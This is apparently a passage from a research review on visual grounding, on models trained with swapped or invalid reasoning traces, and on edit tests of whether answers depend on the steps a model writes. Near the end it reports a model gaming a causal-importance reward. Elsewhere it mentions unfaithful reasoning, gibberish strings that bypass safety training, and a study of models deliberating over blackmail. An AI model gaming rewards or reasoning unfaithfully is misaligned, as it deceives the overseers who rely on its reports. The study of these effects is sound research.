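HINT and SCR did not clearly improve on the models without human labels. VisFIS did, and its advantage disappeared with random labels, so the human labels did more than regularise the model.

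The size of that contribution depends on the comparison. On CLEVR-XAI, which uses computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, VisFIS beat its random version by 10.5 points. But the random labels made the model worse there by training it to be confident without the evidence it needed. VisFIS beat the best model without human labels by 4.7 points, which is a fairer estimate of the benefit.

### The 2024 replies

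In 2024, Daniel Reich and Tanja Schultz argued in two papers that earlier experiments had underestimated grounding. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* criticises the usual practice of marking a region as relevant if its box overlaps the right part of the image, without checking what the detector recognised there. If the detector mistakes a cow for something else, training the model to rely on that region won't help it answer "cow".

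In GQA, a collection of questions based on Visual Genome's scene graphs, only 30% of the training questions had all the visual information needed to answer them. When Reich and Schultz also checked names and attributes, they found that more than half of the objects marked as relevant were irrelevant. They corrected the training inputs and labels, then tested on questions whose inputs contained the necessary information. On the shifted test, HINT went from 1.1 points worse than ordinary training to 1.6 points better. The advantage of VisFIS grew from 1.7 to 6.3 points.

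This is good evidence that poor labels can hide the benefits of grounding, but it doesn't support the original explanation of HINT's 7-point gain on VQA-CP, which came with the uncorrected labels. The corrections brought no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, whose human attention maps HINT had used. Reich and Schultz suggest that this is because VQA-HAT's image annotations are too sparse and its common-sense questions are less closely tied to particular objects.

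Their other paper, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, argues that tests should require both grounding and correct reasoning for a right answer. On VQA-CP, UpDn answered 36% of the questions correctly without relying on the relevant objects and only 14% while relying on them. A test like this can't show much about grounding, because a model can improve its score without grounding its answers.

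They therefore built GQA-AUG, in which the question stays the same but the relevant object changes. The model receives each object as a list of numbers that encodes its name, attributes and position, so the researchers could turn a cat into a dog by editing those numbers. UpDn's accuracy was 40% on the original questions and 16% on the altered ones. After training on corrected inputs, it reached 64% on the altered questions, without an extra training objective for where to look. Only about 3% of the altered questions were answered correctly without proper grounding.

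Given the replies, the 2020 experiment shows only that relevant regions weren't needed for the gains on VQA-CP. It can't show that better grounding would be useless on a test that requires it.

### The same control for scene graphs

For scene graphs, the equivalent experiment would reward one group of models for graphs that match the image and another for graphs that match a different image. Both groups would start from the same model and use the same questions, prompt, output format and answer reward.

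For the photograph of the mug and the laptop, the wrong reference could come from another photograph of a mug and a laptop. A graph of a kitchen would reward the model for naming objects that aren't there, which could do harm, as random labels did in VisFIS. The borrowed graph should also have the same number of objects and relations as the correct one, so that both groups have the same incentive to write long or short graphs.

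Suppose "left of" and "right of" are equally common in the borrowed graphs, and a matching relation earns the earlier bonus of 0.5. GRPO then gives these average advantages to the four responses about the mug:

| Response | Relation in the graph | Answer | True graph | Borrowed graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | mug left of laptop | left | +1.34 | +0.89 |
| B | mug right of laptop | left | +0.45 | +0.89 |
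| C | mug left of laptop | right | −0.45 | −0.89 |
| D | mug right of laptop | right | −1.34 | −0.89 |

The two right answers, A and B, have a combined advantage of +1.79 in both groups, so training favours right answers equally in each. The two true graphs, A and C, have a combined advantage of +0.89 in one group and zero in the other. However, if mugs were usually on the left in the borrowed graphs, the model would learn from the reward to write "left of" without looking, so the relations need to be balanced.

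A third group, the control that SpatialThinker lacked, should write graphs in the same format without any reward for their content. If both rewarded groups beat the control by the same amount, the truth of the graphs didn't cause the gain. If only the group with true graphs beats it, their truth mattered. If the group with borrowed graphs does worse than the control, false graphs did harm, which explains part of the gap between the two rewarded groups. The test questions should include mirrored photographs or altered scenes like those in GQA-AUG, because otherwise all three groups could do well by using shortcuts.

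A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment with this control, though one may exist. Some projects already have most of what such an experiment needs. *Scene Graph Thinking* rewards the answer, the format, and the objects named in the reasoning, and a control version could check those objects against another image. *MomaGraph* (2025) trains a 7B model to write scene graphs for household tasks, with a reward that includes terms for format and length.

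*Think, Look, and Revise* (2026) reports that adding 5% random noise to the reference boxes in a grounding reward lowered average performance by only 0.63 points, and presents this as a sign of robustness. But a box that is off by a few pixels still marks the right object, and the result would look much the same if the position of the boxes hardly mattered. Replacing the reference boxes with boxes from another image would show whether the model is robust to small errors or position hardly matters.

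In a more drastic control, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026, *Same Reward, Different Skills*) trained vision-language models by reinforcement learning without any images, then tested them with images. The 3B model still gained about half as much as it did when trained with real images, and the 7B model nearly four fifths as much. Much of the improvement from this kind of training may therefore have little to do with what the training images show.

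They also found that an answer-only reward can teach a model to look at the image if the questions require it. In one task, the question never named the target, so the model had to find it in the image. Rewarding only the answer and the format raised a 7B model's accuracy at finding the target from 42.5% to 87.5% on scenes more crowded than any in training.

A reward with no information about correctness sometimes raises accuracy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random rewards did little for a language model early in its original training, but some runs that started from a later stage of that training reached high accuracy. A scene-graph control could therefore give different results for different starting models, so researchers would need to run it on several.

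## Models trained on wrong reasoning traces

Irrelevant image regions helped the 2020 models as much as relevant ones did. Researchers have since tried something similar with written reasoning, training language models on steps from a different problem. On mazes, these models did at least as well as models trained on correct steps. On arithmetic, they did as well only on short problems. On problems with fifteen operations, they got 20% right, compared with 99% for a model trained on correct steps.

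### Mazes and search traces

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small language models to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. The input gives the start, goal and walls. The answer is a plan, which is correct if every move goes between neighbouring free cells and the last move ends at the goal.

Before the plan, the model writes a trace of A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps an "open list" of cells it has found but not yet explored from, and ranks each cell *n* by

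$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here g is the number of steps from the start, and h is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A cell five steps from the start, and four columns and two rows from the goal, has f = g + h = 5 + 6 = 11. A\* repeatedly closes the open cell with the lowest f and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. Once it closes the goal, it can read off the path. The trace has one entry for each cell that A\* adds or closes, with the cell's coordinates, g and h.

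These rules are strict enough for a program to replay a model's trace and flag the first violation, such as adding a wall cell, closing a cell that isn't on the open list, or closing one when another open cell has a lower f. The program also checks that the search reaches the goal and that the plan matches the search. This gives an exact measure of trace validity, which is rarely possible for reasoning in ordinary language.

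The models had the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B but started from random weights, so they learned only from the maze data. One was trained on 50,000 mazes with their A\* traces and plans, and another on the same mazes and plans without the traces. A third was trained on the same mazes and correct plans, but each maze came with the trace of another maze, picked at random. A swapped trace is a valid search of some maze and has the right form, but it is unrelated to the maze it is paired with.

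All the training mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which makes mazes without loops. The out-of-distribution tests used four other generators, with 1,000 mazes from each. These are the results in the paper's first version:

| Test mazes | Plans only | Correct traces | Valid traces among right plans | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (as in training) | 4.0% | 50.1% | 95.2% | 51.6% |
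| Kruskal (no loops) | 2.1% | 49.7% | 96.2% | 51.9% |
| Depth-first (long corridors) | 2.8% | 30.8% | 82.1% | 41.7% |
| Drunkard's walk (open caves) | 0.0% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 26.0% |
| Random walls | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The fourth column is for the model trained on correct traces. The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid one.

Training on either correct or swapped traces raised accuracy on familiar mazes from 4% to about 50%. On the caves and the long corridors, models trained on swapped traces did much better. Swapped traces also helped more when models were trained on random-wall mazes. Accuracy on new mazes of that kind was 56.2% with correct traces and 89.1% with swapped ones. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since different initial weights gave 64.9% with correct traces and 86.8% with swapped ones, and a different shuffle of the traces gave 86.4%.

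The model trained on correct traces may have done worse on unfamiliar mazes, such as the caves, because it relied on the traces it wrote. In an error analysis in the paper's 2026 version, 36% of the responses from the Wilson model with correct traces, over all five test sets, contained a trace that the program couldn't parse. A broken trace will spoil the plan if the model relies on it, but won't affect a model that has learned to disregard its trace. The model with correct traces didn't always use them, though, since in another 8% of responses the search followed every rule and the plan then departed from it.

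### What GRPO rewarded

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further with GRPO, sampling 16 responses at a time. They call the rewards verifiable but give no formula. In a position paper from the same group, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) describe the method as outcome-based, meaning that it favours responses whose solutions pass an external check. The reward therefore depended only on whether the final plan was correct, regardless of the trace before it.

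Accuracy rose. Among right plans, the share with a valid trace edged up from 97.1% to 98.2% for the Wilson model and fell from 81.1% to 43.4% for the random-wall model. The researchers also used GRPO on Wilson models that had learned from a mixture of correct and swapped traces:

| Swapped share of training traces | Right plans, before | Right plans, after | Valid traces among right plans, before | Valid traces among right plans, after |
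|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 64.7% | 82.5% | 84.9% | 91.9% |
| Half | 61.8% | 87.9% | 81.2% | 73.6% |
| Three quarters | 60.0% | 91.2% | 30.3% | 13.2% |

The abstract's claim that trace validity did not improve is too strong, because validity did improve in the first row. The results show that validity can rise or fall while accuracy rises. This is consistent with Wen and colleagues' formula, in which an answer-only reward favours sound reasoning only to the extent that it produces correct answers more often than unsound reasoning. On these mazes, sound reasoning has little advantage in accuracy.

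This run never rewarded intermediate steps, though it is sometimes cited as evidence against rewarding them. If anything, it supports premise 1 of the argument for graph rewards, that an answer-only reward is the same for sound and unsound reasoning that reaches the same answer.

### Arithmetic with checkable steps

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tried the same swap on iGSM, a generator of grade-school word problems. Vardhan Palod and Subbarao Kambhampati worked on both this paper and the maze study.

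One problem is about the animals in a salt marsh. Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is a part of the gut). The number of manatees in the marsh is 3 more than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs the marsh contains. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. The correct trace is:

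1. Ilea per manatee: 18.
2. Manatees in the marsh: 3 + 18 = 21.
3. Salivary glands per manatee: 21.
4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16.
5. Organs in the marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14.

The problem also mentions walruses in an estuary, which the model should ignore. It counts as five operations. Since the generator sets which quantities depend on which, a program can check every step of a trace. It checks that each name was defined earlier, that each step uses the right quantities, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the trace ends with the quantity in the question.

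The models have 124 million parameters and again started from random weights. They trained on problems of up to 15 operations. Besides correct and swapped traces, the researchers trained models on answers without traces, and on traces in which the words and numbers of roughly the first 30% of sentences were shuffled.

| Operations | Correct traces | First 30% scrambled | Swapped traces | No trace |
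|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 66.4% | 84.6% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 95.4% | 36.6% | 58.2% |
| 12 | 100.0% | 89.8% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| 15 | 98.8% | 74.9% | 19.9% | 24.7% |
| 20 (beyond training) | 83.3% | 43.5% | 16.5% | 18.0% |
| 23 (beyond training) | 58.0% | 27.8% | 17.4% | 17.7% |

A program that always answers 0 would score about 15%, because once a zero appears, every later multiplication also gives zero. From 15 operations on, the model trained on swapped traces did barely better than that program. Its average over the whole training range was still 82%, but 57% of those test problems had five operations or fewer.

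Training on swapped traces also gave lower accuracy than training without traces, by 18 points on problems with eight operations and 22 points on problems with ten. Using swapped traces with the same number of operations as the real solution made almost no difference, so the length mismatch didn't cause the drop. A second seed changed the accuracy of the swapped runs by less than five points at every level the researchers compared.

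The model wrote nearly the same trace for two sample problems, one about shark bones and the other about newts and skinks. Each trace was three lines about canned peas and canned broth, with every value zero, and was followed by the right answer. The training problems don't predict which unrelated trace will follow, so the model seems to have learned to write a typical one and work out the answer elsewhere in the network, which is good enough for two or three operations.

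### Invalid traces that still carry the answer

The model trained on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones too, even when its answer was right. The trace was invalid for 0.5% of its correct answers at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations passed every check on grammar and arithmetic, and their mistakes could be found only by comparing them with the problem.

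But most of those mistakes happened not to change the answer, for reasons specific to this task. Of the 750 right answers with invalid traces at 23 operations, 234 had a step that used the wrong quantity but got the same value. In one, the model added 7 to the number of an owl's cells instead of its organs, and both were zero. In another 119, a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero. The answers in these cases still agree with the numbers in the trace. The traces are invalid, but they are not evidence against the answers depending causally on them, and Puduppully and colleagues say they didn't measure causal dependence.

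None of the scrambled traces passed the checker, yet accuracy at 15 operations was 50 points higher with them than with no trace. In one sample, the model wrote a block of jumbled words and numbers, and two of the readable sentences after it used correct values from the jumble. In another, it took a 5 where it needed 19, which made the final answer wrong. A trace can therefore score zero for validity and still contain the intermediate results the model needs. Scrambling everything removed the benefit, and accuracy at 15 operations was 4.8%.

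Well-formed traces can also make a model seem to plan more than it does. Earlier researchers found that models trained on iGSM compute only the quantities a question requires, and took this as a sign of planning. But in the training problems, the question always concerns the last quantity in the chain. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about a different quantity in problems of 20 operations, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more irrelevant sentences. Nearly all the extra steps belonged to the original chain, so the model had partly learned a habit that fitted the training questions. It still left out unnecessary steps in more than 90% of correct answers, so habit probably doesn't fully explain its behavior.

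### Why the mazes came out differently

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how many calculations must be done in sequence. A network has a fixed number of layers, 12 in their models, so it can do only a limited number of dependent calculations before it must write something down. In a problem with 15 operations, each step needs the result of the previous one. Correct traces store those results in the text, while swapped traces store nothing useful. The unfamiliar mazes have a different layout but the same 30 by 30 grid, so they may not require more sequential calculations than the training mazes.

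This account is plausible, but nobody has tested it on the mazes. One could test it by training on small mazes and checking whether the swapped traces lose their advantage on larger ones. The form of the answer may also matter, because a maze plan is a long list of moves, and each move the model writes can help it find the next, while the answer in iGSM is a single number.

The maze result also weakened when Valmeekam and colleagues started from a model already trained on general text. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the search written out in English.

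| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Plans only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

They read these preliminary figures as a sign that their findings can extend to such models, because swapped traces gave large gains over the untrained model. Training on plans alone is a fairer baseline. Compared with that, swapped traces gave no meaningful gains and scored 23 points lower in the caves. Correct traces scored 21 points higher on the depth-first mazes but 8 points lower in the caves. The content of the traces therefore clearly mattered in this model.

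### The critics' inference

Kambhampati and colleagues argue from the maze results and related work that the benefit of intermediate steps must come from something other than their meaning, because steps about the wrong problem also helped. They conclude that readers should stop treating such text as a record of reasoning, and that developers who only want accuracy have no reason to require that it make sense.

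As an alternative, they propose to think of the intermediate text as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some text PA that makes a right answer more likely:

$$P(\text{right answer} \mid T + PA) > P(\text{right answer} \mid T)$$

Training then teaches the model to write a suitable PA for each task, and the inequality doesn't require PA to be readable. The researchers cite gibberish strings that get past a model's safety training as examples of text that affects a model's output without meaning anything to people. They also report that accuracy on the mazes was high when all the traces were correct or all were swapped, and lower for mixtures, which suggests to them that the traces' consistency matters more than their correctness. In another study by their group, on question answering, models fine-tuned on incorrect traces outperformed those fine-tuned on correct ones.

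The inequality is hard to dispute, but it doesn't distinguish between the two sides, because a correct intermediate result is also text that makes the right answer more likely. The maze study claims only that intermediate text doesn't *have* to be meaningful to help, and its experiments establish that. It doesn't follow that meaning isn't what helps, because on iGSM, removing the meaning removed the whole benefit.

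Even for the mazes, equal accuracy doesn't show that the two models solve the problem the same way. The model trained on correct traces may follow the search in its trace, while the model trained on swapped traces may use the same stretch of text as time to compute. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found evidence for the second possibility: meaningless filler such as rows of dots raised accuracy across several tasks and models, and what the models computed at the dots was specific to each example. Earlier work that Puduppully and colleagues review found that filler nearly matched real reasoning on a task whose parts can be done in parallel, but didn't replace reasoning that has to go step by step. This fits the contrast between the mazes and the long arithmetic problems.

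### From imitation to rewards

In the main experiments on both tasks, the models learned their traces by imitation, so a model given a swapped trace had to reproduce something it couldn't work out from the question. With a reward for true steps, the model instead writes several attempts, and training reinforces those with more true steps. *Milestones over Outcome* (2026) uses such a reward in geometry, where a program checks each sub-goal and the reward is the share the model gets right. An attempt with 80% of its sub-goals right gets a higher reward than one with 20%, even if both end in a wrong answer. We can't judge from the swapped-trace experiments how well such a reward works, and the rubric rewards in mathematics are closer evidence.

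*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) directly tested models trained by reinforcement learning by replacing each model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length that the model had written for other questions. The probability of the original answer fell in every model. The models were therefore using their reasoning as more than filler, although the borrowed text may also have misled them.

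Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found more variation. They cut a model's reasoning off after each token and compared the probability of its final answer at that point with the probability after the full reasoning. If the answer is already likely at the start, the reasoning has little causal importance. Rewarding a 3B model only for its final answers lowered causal importance on 19 of 40 tasks. On tasks where causal importance ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well. Causal importance rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

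Yu and colleagues then added a reward for causal importance and another for reasoning that let a separate model recover the answer. Both properties improved, but accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer-only reward. So a reward can make a model depend more on what it writes, which is premise 4 of the argument for graph rewards.

### What carries over to scene graphs

Experiments that reward graphs of photographs also need a control, such as rewarding graphs taken from other photographs. On the mazes, swapped traces produced the same large gain as correct ones, so the gain from correct traces did not prove that the model had learned to search. Writing a graph also gives the model extra computation, as writing a trace does, because even a small graph adds dozens of tokens before the answer.

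The size of the maze effect probably doesn't carry over to SpatialThinker, which started from a model that could already describe photographs. The maze models had at most about 380 million parameters and were trained only on mazes. Mazes and word problems are also already text, so the trace only works out their consequences, whereas a model writing a scene graph has to turn pixels into objects and relations. *Ablate-to-Validate* (2026) tested vision-language models that produce coded depth information before they answer. When the codes were discrete tokens, random or constant replacements severely hurt performance and true depth values greatly improved it. When they were continuous vectors, the content mattered much less. Scene graphs consist of discrete tokens, so their content may matter too, but depth codes aren't graphs and the result needs repeating.

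The iGSM model trained on swapped traces got every one-operation arithmetic problem right, and answering whether the mug is left of the laptop also takes only one comparison. On questions like that, true and borrowed graphs might do equally well even if true graphs help a great deal with harder ones. A fair experiment would therefore sort its test questions by how many relations each one combines, and include some that combine ten.

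## Editing the structure to see whether the answer follows

Researchers can test whether a trained model's answer depends causally on the steps it writes by editing those steps and asking for the answer again. Swapped traces test only whether a model needs true steps in its training. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) edited the steps of twelve language models. The largest model gave the answer that followed from the edited structure 83% of the time when the structure was a grading rubric, but only 17% when it was a program trace.

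### One edit, one new answer

Somov and colleagues chose tasks in which a fixed rule computes the answer from the structure, so each edit to the structure implies exactly one new answer. In one example, a student explains why removing each successive electron from silicon takes more energy. The model fills in a rubric of eight true-or-false items, and the grade is the number marked true. Qwen-3 8B marked seven items true and gave a 7. The researchers then changed one of the seven to false, leaving the question and the student's text unchanged, and the model gave a 6.

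In one code example, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace contains *y* = 4 and the output is 8. If the researchers change the trace to *y* = 7, the output that follows from it is 14.

The researchers put an error into the model's structure when it was correct, as in these two examples, and replaced it with the correct structure when it was wrong. They then used the edited structure as the start of the model's own response, ending it with words such as "Final grade:" so that the model could add only the answer.

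The models came from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families and had between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters. The researchers switched off Qwen 3's built-in reasoning to keep the comparison fair.

### Two measures of agreement

Let *m* be the structure a model writes, *y* its answer and *C* the rule that computes the answer from the structure. Asterisks mark the structure and the answer after the edit. The two measures are

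$$F_{\text{own}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{C(m_i) = y_i\}, \qquad F_{\text{both}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{C(m_i) = y_i \text{ and } C(m_i^*) = y_i^*\}$$

The first is the share of answers that agree with the model's own structure. The second is the share that agree both before and after the edit.

A model can follow an edit and still fail the second measure. In another grading example, the model marked four items as true but gave a 6. (The paper says this rubric supports a 6, which doesn't match the four true items.) After the researchers put in the correct rubric, which has two true items, the model gave a 2. The case still counts as a failure because of the earlier miscount.

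A gap between the measures doesn't prove that a model fails to use its structure. Suppose a model always uses the rubric but miscounts one time in five, at random. It scores 0.80 on the first measure and 0.64 on the second, a gap of 16 points. Looking at agreement after the edit alone helps distinguish these random errors from a failure to use the structure.

| Structure | Own structure | After the edit | Both | Gap |
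|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric (RiceChem, 1,233 questions) | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 18 points |
| Fact-checking list (AVeriTeC, 178) | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 24 points |
| Table query (TabFact, 1,252) | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 7 points |
| Code trace (CRUXEval, 788) | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 24 points |

These averages cover all twelve models. Somov and colleagues report gaps of around 18 to 23 points on three of the datasets and a fall from about 0.72 to 0.49 in fact checking, which are the averages without the largest Qwen model. There is a case for leaving that model out of the fact-checking figures, because the scoring program probably couldn't read many of its answers. It got only 40% of the verdicts right, while guessing between "supported" and "refuted" would get half right.

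With rubrics, the models followed the edited version almost as often as their own, so ordinary miscounting could explain most of the gap. With fact-checking and code, agreement fell by about 15 points after the edit, which is better evidence that the models neglected the structure. With table queries, agreement rose, probably because many of the models' own queries were faulty. When a program ran those queries, only 28% of the true-or-false answers were right.

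### When the model doesn't need the structure

The largest Qwen model got 71% of the code questions right, more than any other model. Its answers agreed with its own traces 74% of the time, but agreed both before and after the edit only 16% of the time. Llama-3.1 70B got 48% right and followed 47% of the edited traces. Somov and colleagues say this suggests that the stronger model computes the output directly from the code. A grade is harder to work out without the rubric because it is a sum over the rubric's items. Models that wrote no structure got 27% of the grades right and 82% of the fact-checking verdicts.

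The researchers also conclude that a structure can improve accuracy without becoming the basis of the answer. In their example, table queries, average accuracy rose from 41% without a query to 49% with one, but only 22% of answers passed the stricter measure. The conclusion is plausible, but this example supports it only weakly. An accuracy of 41% on true-or-false questions is worse than guessing, and Qwen-3 32B rose from 28% to 73%, so part of the improvement may be in formatting.

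### Three remedies

One remedy is to have the model write the structure and pass it to a tool, which applies the rule to compute the answer. In most of the tests across eight models, this shrank the gap to less than 3 points. Two small models still had gaps of 18 and 26 points on rubrics, perhaps because they had trouble writing the tool call.

When a tool calculates the answer from the structure, the answer depends on the structure by design, as in a neuro-symbolic predictor. The edit test then checks only whether the model copies the edited structure into the tool call. Somov and colleagues interpret the improvement partly as a sign that the models had struggled with the calculation and, on code, that they had bypassed the trace. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the tool both does the calculation and prevents the bypass.

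The tool also lowered average accuracy, from 49% to 28% on table queries, from 59% to 50% on fact checking and from 40% to 30% on code. Grading accuracy hardly changed. With a tool, any mistake in the structure carries over into the answer. Without it, the models had probably reached some right answers by ignoring a faulty structure.

Stronger instructions had mixed effects. The researchers told the models that someone might have altered the structure and that they should trust it over the original input. In the strongest version, the researchers called the structure "the ultimate truth". With that version, Qwen-3 8B's score for agreement both before and after the edit rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on rubrics but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 in fact checking. Llama-3.1 8B's score fell from 0.27 to 0.17 on rubrics and rose from 0.26 to 0.35 in fact checking.

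Some larger models improved a lot in fact checking, although Somov and colleagues describe the improvements as limited. Qwen-3 32B went from 0.50 to 0.76 and Llama-3.1 70B from 0.59 to 0.75. These models could follow an edited checklist, and often did when instructed to. But the instructions also lowered Qwen-3 32B's ordinary fact-checking accuracy from 72% to 58%. On code, the largest Qwen model stayed at around 0.15 whatever the instructions.

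The remaining remedy changes the model itself. The researchers used Direct Preference Optimization, the method behind *SceneAlign*, on pairs of responses to an edited structure. The preferred response gives the answer that follows from the edit, and the rejected one keeps the old answer. These are the scores for agreement both before and after the edit:

| Structure | Qwen-3 8B, before training | After | Llama-3.1 8B, before training | After |
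|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Fact-checking list | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Table query | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Code trace | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

The trained models' scores are averages over three runs. Qwen's rubric result is the clearest improvement. Llama's gain on code may be due to chance, because its score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.14.

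Qwen's fact-checking result shows that the first measure can mislead, because a model can agree with its own structure almost perfectly while hardly depending on it. Training raised the model's accuracy from 63% to 92%, and its verdicts came to agree with its own checklists 93% of the time. But it followed at most 36% of the edits, since following more would have raised its score on the stricter measure above 0.29.

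This kind of training rewards a model for giving the answer that follows from a structure, whatever the structure contains. If an edited graph has the mug to the right of the laptop, the preferred answer is "right", even though the photograph shows the mug on the left. Graph rewards, by contrast, score the contents of the graph, regardless of whether the answer follows from them.

### Is it wrong to ignore the edit?

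After the researchers change the trace, the function still turns 3 into 8, so the test fails a model that correctly answers 8. This is a serious objection to the code results, because the prompt asks for the function's return value. The objection matters less for grading, where the prompt defines the grade as the number of true items, so a model that keeps the old grade is breaking an instruction. Fact checking is in between, because the prompt asks for a verdict based on the checklist but doesn't state how to combine several yes-or-no answers into one. The model has to infer that rule from a few worked examples.

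Corrections mostly avoid this conflict, since a corrected structure fits the input. Most models still followed corrections less readily than inserted errors, which suggests that contradiction isn't the only reason they ignore edits. But the researchers could correct a structure only where the model had made a mistake, and those questions are probably harder. A model that misread the input once may misread it again, and the correction then conflicts with its reading.

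Edits to a model's reasoning may have little effect simply because the model didn't write them. *Thought Branches*, a 2025 paper on how models reason about decisions such as whether to blackmail someone, compares several ways of changing a chain of thought. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other models had effects close to zero, and the model often ignored them or quickly wrote something that overrode them. Sentences the model produced itself when the researchers resampled its reasoning had much larger effects. Edit tests can therefore understate how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning. The models in *Breaking the Chain* had no room to write anything that overrode an edit, but they could still ignore it.

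These were also general-purpose models, which the researchers had not trained with rewards for the content of their structures. Such training could make models depend more on their structures by making the structures more reliable. Training for reasoning in general may reduce that dependence, since *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) cites work in which models followed a corrupted step less often after such training. Batra and colleagues didn't run an edit test on SpatialThinker, so how much it depends on its graphs is unknown.

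An edit test for scene graphs could use photographs for which the model writes a wrong relation and gives a wrong answer. If the researcher corrects the relation and the answer becomes right, the graph caused the change, and the model never had to contradict the photograph.

### Rewards for agreement

In the mug example, a reward for agreement can discourage B's lucky answer without encouraging C's wrong one, which no fixed bonus for a right graph could do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a right graph 0.5, and an answer that agrees with its own graph another 0.5:

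| Response | Relation in the graph | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | mug left of laptop | left | 2 | +1.63 |
| B | mug right of laptop | left | 1 | 0 |
| C | mug left of laptop | right | 0.5 | −0.82 |
| D | mug right of laptop | right | 0.5 | −0.82 |

Training now reinforces only A. If both bonuses increase slightly to 0.6 each, B falls below the mean, and C and D remain below it.

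Kancheti and colleagues trained a vision-language model in roughly this way. A language model judges whether the answer follows from the reasoning, and the reward applies only when the answer is right. They tried several ways of combining the rewards:

| Training | Accuracy | Reasoning contradicts answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Consistency and box rewards added to the total | 65.0% | 4.2% |
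| Consistency and box rewards as multipliers | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Separate advantage for consistency | 66.2% | 0.5% |
| Separate advantages for consistency, true statements and boxes | 67.2% | 1.7% |

The last two versions raise the weight on each extra reward when that reward's average falls below a target and lower it when the average is above the target. Contradictions nearly disappeared, and accuracy rose slightly. But even the best version scored only 3 points higher than the untrained model did when it answered without any reasoning (64.2%).

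The judge receives the text but not the image, so it accepts reasoning that misreads the photograph as long as the answer matches. A model can also earn the reward by choosing an answer first and then writing reasoning to support it. Without an edit test, near-perfect agreement could be as uninformative as it was for Qwen-3 8B in fact checking.

Other projects with vision-language models reward related properties. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) shuffles the options of a multiple-choice question, has the model answer again from the same reasoning, and rewards it if the two answers agree. This penalises choosing by position, but a model that ignores its reasoning and answers from the image would still earn the reward. *GRPO-CARE* (2025) gives a response a bonus when a slowly updated copy of the model assigns the correct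 answer a higher probability given that response's reasoning than given the reasoning in the other responses. Like the caption rewards, this measures how useful the text is to a reader, which doesn't guarantee that the model uses it.

In the individual results for the seven benchmarks, right answers after insufficient captions average 8.7% for Li and colleagues' 7B model, both with and without their caption reward. The averages printed in their paper, however, suggest that the reward slightly reduced such answers.

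*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* combines a reward of this kind with an edit test. Its models zoom in on parts of an image as they reason. The reward favours small crops from which another model can answer the question. Without the size condition, the model cropped almost the whole image. The researchers then replaced the crops with ones from the wrong part of the image. On the V\* benchmark, accuracy fell by 3.7 points, compared with 1.6 points for the model they had built on. The reward may have increased dependence on the crops, but 3.7 points is about seven questions. Putting mistakes into the text lowered accuracy by 17.8 points, so the model still relied far more on its words than on its crops. The researchers found no consistent link between more faithful reasoning and higher accuracy.

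### Rewards for dependence

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues went further and rewarded the model for making its answer depend on its reasoning. Their causal importance reward is larger the more the answer's probability changes when the reasoning is cut short. In their experiments, this reward also led the model to write more task-specific steps.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, tried the same reward on another model, Gemma-3-4B, and the model learned to game the measure. Its reasoning shrank to an average of 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 under an answer-only reward, and only 30% of its chains explicitly derived the answer. Its accuracy on new kinds of logic problems and games was 34.2%, below the untrained model's 37.0%. If the reasoning contains little useful information, the answer is close to a guess, and almost any cut to the reasoning can change it. Rewarding the model for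 changing its answer when someone inserts a mistake made it correct itself less often, since a model that catches the mistake gets a lower reward.

Their alternative keeps every step but shuffles the order:

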